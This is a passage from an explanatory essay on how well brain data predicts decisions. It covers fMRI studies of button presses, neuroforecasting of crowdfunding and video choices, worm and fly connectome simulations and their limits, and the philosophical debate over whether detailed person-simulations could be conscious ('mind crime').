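The job site can record which adverts the bookkeeper clicks on, but not what happens in her brain as she reads them. A predictor could measure her brain activity while she decides and look for patterns that usually come before saying yes. It could also use many people's scans to model how brains respond to what people see and hear. The most ambitious option is neural-level simulation, which would reconstruct her brain's wiring and simulate its activity. To judge what any of these methods adds, we need to know how well the predictor could have done from her behaviour alone, or by asking her.

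### Left button or right button

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) had people lie in a scanner and watch a screen showing a letter that changed twice a second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. By their own account, they made 89 percent of their decisions in the second before pressing.

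The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the patterns that came before left and right presses. In a region at the very front of the brain, the patterns carried information about the choice 7 seconds before people said they had made it. Blood oxygen responds slowly, so the underlying activity may have come up to 10 seconds before. Earlier experiments had found a lead time of only a few hundred milliseconds.

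The forecasts were not very accurate. *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012) reports that they were right 60 percent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. A follow-up study with a more powerful scanner, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), reached 57 percent.

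Lages and Jaworska then repeated the task without a scanner and tried to predict each press from the one before it. Soon and colleagues had kept only the 12 of their 36 participants who pressed the two buttons about equally often. When Lages and Jaworska applied the same rule, the previous press alone predicted the next one 61.6 percent of the time. When they included everyone except one person, who had pressed one button too often to analyse, accuracy fell to 55.4 percent, not significantly better than chance. Selecting people with balanced totals may have favoured those who tended to alternate, whose presses are easier to predict.

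The scanner might have picked up activity left over from the previous press. If someone usually switches buttons, that activity can help predict the next press without showing that the brain has started to decide.

Soon and colleagues checked for activity left over from earlier presses, and the average press came about 22 seconds after the start of its trial, which gave that activity time to fade. The accuracy of their predictions also started at chance, rose before the decision and fell afterwards, a pattern that leftover activity wouldn't obviously produce. Lages and Jaworska accept that their results aren't enough to dismiss the original finding. The scans may well have contained early information about the choice, but nobody has shown that they gave better predictions than a record of earlier presses would. Aaronson's program guessed key presses correctly about 70 percent of the time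 from such a record alone, although the conditions were different.

Brain data did slightly better in an earlier experiment, in which people secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, then waited before doing the calculation. Activity in one brain region predicted the choice 71 percent of the time. In their own version of the experiment, Lages and Jaworska used each person's previous choice to predict the next one and were right 64.1 percent of the time. The two figures come from different groups of 8 and 11 people, so the gap could be chance. These people already knew what they were going to do, so asking them would presumably have been more accurate than either method.

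Nobody asked the button pressers for a forecast seven seconds ahead, so there is no such comparison for them. It is also unclear how firm their choices were at that point. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, the team said it still had to investigate whether people could reverse a decision their brains had prepared. A choice between two buttons with nothing at stake is very different from a choice between jobs.

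### Forecasting a crowd from thirty brains

Brain scans have done better at neuroforecasting, which means predicting what groups will like. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) scanned people while they decided whether to give money to 36 crowdfunded film projects on Kickstarter. One randomly chosen decision counted for real. The researchers then asked 2,956 people online to choose between pairs of the same projects. A second experiment used 32 online videos and 992 people. After exclusions, the scanned groups had 32 and 33 members.

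The brain forecasts used activity in two regions during the first few seconds of each presentation. The nucleus accumbens responds when people anticipate something good, and the medial prefrontal cortex helps combine different considerations into a judgement. The table shows how much of the variation in online popularity each forecast accounted for.

| Forecast based on | Film projects | Videos |
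|---|---|---|
| Choices of the scanned group | 10% | 0.5% |
| Brain activity of the scanned group | 25% | 22% |
| Both | 31% | 23% |

The brain forecast had a small advantage because it used two measurements, while the behaviour forecast used one. After a standard correction for this, the brain forecast's score is about 21 percent for the films, compared with 7 percent for behaviour, and about 16 percent for the videos, compared with zero. But the researchers fitted these formulas to the same films and videos they scored them on, so forecasts for new ones would probably be less accurate.

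Genevsky and colleagues explain the result by splitting what a film is worth to someone into two parts:

value to a person = part that most people share + part peculiar to that person

Suppose a film's page shows an appealing dog. Nearly everyone feels some interest, but one student also has a friend who makes films, and another is short of money. Their choices reflect all of these influences, while the early response in the nucleus accumbens may mostly reflect the shared interest. Consistent with this, people's responses to the same film were more alike in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict what each person chose but not what the crowd preferred.

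If this is right, the behaviour of people in the laboratory should forecast a crowd well when the crowd resembles them, as it did for the films. Among the quarter of online participants most similar to the scanned group in age, education and so on, behaviour accounted for 19 percent of the variation and brain activity for 21 percent. Among the least similar quarter, behaviour accounted for 8 percent and brain activity for 23 percent.

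For the videos, however, behaviour accounted for less than 1 percent even in the most similar quarter. This may be partly because the tasks differed. People in the scanner could skip a video at any time after the first few seconds, while people online watched 15 seconds and then said whether they wanted to continue.

The online choices were also a poor guide to the real market, correlating at only 0.12 with the original crowdfunding results and 0.24 with the original video results. These newer results justify the claim that brain data can help when a company has access to only a few dozen unrepresentative people, though it might not be needed if the company could survey a few hundred of its actual customers. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017) had made the broader claim that brain data could replace behavioural forecasts of crowdfunding.

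An alien might find the method more useful than a company would, because it can't ask itself whether a dog is appealing but could measure the reaction in thirty people without understanding it. The alien could learn which of several jobs most people find appealing, but much less about whether the bookkeeper will take one of them. To predict her decision, it could ask her the lowest wage she would accept. In Krueger and Mueller's interviews, people's answers to that question predicted their real decisions.

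### Predicting the brain instead of the decision

Some models do the reverse and predict brain activity from what a person is watching or hearing. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Meta model that won the 2025 Algonauts contest, which sets this task. The model uses a film's pictures, sound and dialogue to predict the fMRI responses of people watching it.

The contest divided the brain into 1,000 areas and scored entries on kinds of film they hadn't trained on. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) reports an average correlation between predicted and real responses of 0.215 for TRIBE and 0.210 for the runner-up. The scores are low partly because fMRI signals are noisy, so even a perfect model wouldn't reach 1.

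Predicting a response to a film is a different task from predicting a decision. TRIBE might forecast activity in the bookkeeper's visual and language areas as she watches a recruitment video, but a second model would have to predict her answer from that activity. Errors in the first model would carry over into the second. A model that predicted her answer directly from the video would probably do just as well, unless the predicted activity contained useful information that was hard to get from the video itself.

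Other models predict a brain's future activity from its past activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one that learned from recordings of 284 roundworms and could forecast their neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. It would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to forecast about two minutes. The model predicts only neural activity, not where the worm will crawl.

### The worm and the fly

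The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986, after some 15 years of tracing neurons by hand. Decades later, no one has managed to predict the worm's behaviour from its wiring alone, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl but doesn't follow chemical trails or learn as a real one does. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, its body and its surroundings, and reproduces the zigzag path that worms take towards an attractive chemical. Someone who has watched a few worms could predict without any brain data that they will move towards the chemical.

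Fruit flies have about 140,000 neurons, and there are now complete maps of their brains. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned one of these maps into a simulation with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They adjusted a single number, which scaled the strength of every connection, until stimulating sugar-sensing neurons produced the right amount of activity in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. They then used the model to predict which other neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and tested the predictions by recording from neurons in real flies and switching them on or off.

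Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but hard to judge without a baseline, because most neurons have nothing to do with feeding and a forecast of "no effect" might often be right. The predictions also mainly concern which neurons matter for a known behaviour, so they don't show what a fly will do when it has several options.

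Recent demonstrations look more like whole animals because they include a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems connected the brain model from Shiu's study to a simulated body, which then produced several behaviours. Eon hadn't yet released the part that linked the model to the body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead builds the fly's wiring into a controller that moves a simulated body.

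A realistic walk is weak evidence that a simulated fly works like a real one. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and colleagues connected a model of a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the result walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. Tuthill and colleagues call their creation "biologically meaningless" and warn that similar models are easy to overinterpret.

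### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each connection affects the next cell. Suppose a neuron makes a fly approach when its total input is above zero. It receives 10 connections from a neuron that detects food, which excite it, and 6 from one that detects danger, which inhibit it. If all the connections are equally strong, the total is 10 − 6 = 4, and the fly approaches. If each danger connection is twice as strong, the total is 10 − 12 = −2, and the fly stays away, even though the wiring diagram is the same.

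Researchers can estimate a connection's effect by stimulating one neuron and recording from the other. The wiring map shows which pairs to test. Only about 0.01 percent of pairs of fly neurons are connected, but that is still around 2 million pairs.

Several other quantities are missing too:

- how easily each neuron fires and how quickly it recovers, which depend on molecules that ordinary wiring maps barely show;
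- chemical signals that spread beyond the connections (the worm has over 300 of one type, neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that no worm simulation includes them);
- direct electrical links between cells, which many maps record incompletely and Shiu's model leaves out;
- how connections change as the animal learns;
- what the neurons are doing when the forecast begins.

Experiments show that these omissions matter. When neurons in worms were stimulated, the signals often took routes that researchers couldn't have predicted from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their connections. Hunger also changes which temperature a fly prefers, even though a hungry fly can have the same wiring as a full one.

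A predictor also can't safely use one animal's wiring map for another. Up to half of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Genetically identical flies can have different lasting habits, such as usually turning left. Watching a particular fly for an afternoon would tell an observer more about which way it usually turns than the best available simulation would.

If all these quantities were measured, a complete simulation of the bookkeeper could in principle predict her better than any record of her behaviour could. Armstrong argues that even this simulation wouldn't show what she wants. It might also raise a moral problem.

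### Could a model of a person be a person?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), warn that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of the bookkeeper's brain and shows it a rejection letter to see how she will take bad news. If the copy is conscious, the predictor has caused real distress to make a forecast, and it may then delete the copy. Bostrom calls such harm "mind crime."

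Speed would make the problem worse. Before the bookkeeper opened her post, a fast predictor could simulate one minute of her reaction to each of a million versions of the letter. That adds up to nearly two years of mostly unpleasant experience.

The argument relies on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what they do, not what they are made of. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and causes distress, avoidance and complaints. A detailed enough simulation contains states that play these roles, so it is in pain. Supporters often imagine replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would keep talking and behaving as before, and it is hard to say at which chip their experience would stop.

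Others think function alone isn't enough for consciousness. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and argued that a simulated brain needn't feel anything either. He thought consciousness depends on the biological powers of real brains. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another, so an ordinary computer could simulate a brain perfectly and have almost no experience.

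Functionalists reply that simulating some things produces the real thing, since a simulated calculator gives real answers even though a simulated storm gets nothing wet. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like arithmetic or wetness, and no experiment has settled the question. Watching the model wouldn't help, because both sides expect a perfect copy of the bookkeeper to insist that she is conscious.

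Coarse behavioural models raise the worry much less, even for a functionalist. The version of prospect theory that predicts she will take the $24 job uses four fitted numbers, and none of them does what fear does in her. The formula reproduces her choice but not the process behind it. Much the same applies to today's simulated flies. People had connected a fly's wiring to video games, and someone online had suggested that this was torture. Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (September 2026) that the virtual flies weren't conscious. Most of the demonstrations he could check didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber one had trained so heavily on a single piece of music that it made little use of what the fly saw.

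Nobody knows at what level of detail, between a four-number formula and a copied brain, we should start to worry that a model of a person is itself a person. A predictor that aimed only for accuracy might keep adding detail and pass that point without noticing. Yudkowsky proposes a test that may label a harmless model as a possible person but must never clear a model that is one. Nobody has such a test for complex models, but a very cautious version could clear simple formulas and reject everything else. A predictor that followed it would have to forecast the bookkeeper's decision with a cruder model than it could have built.
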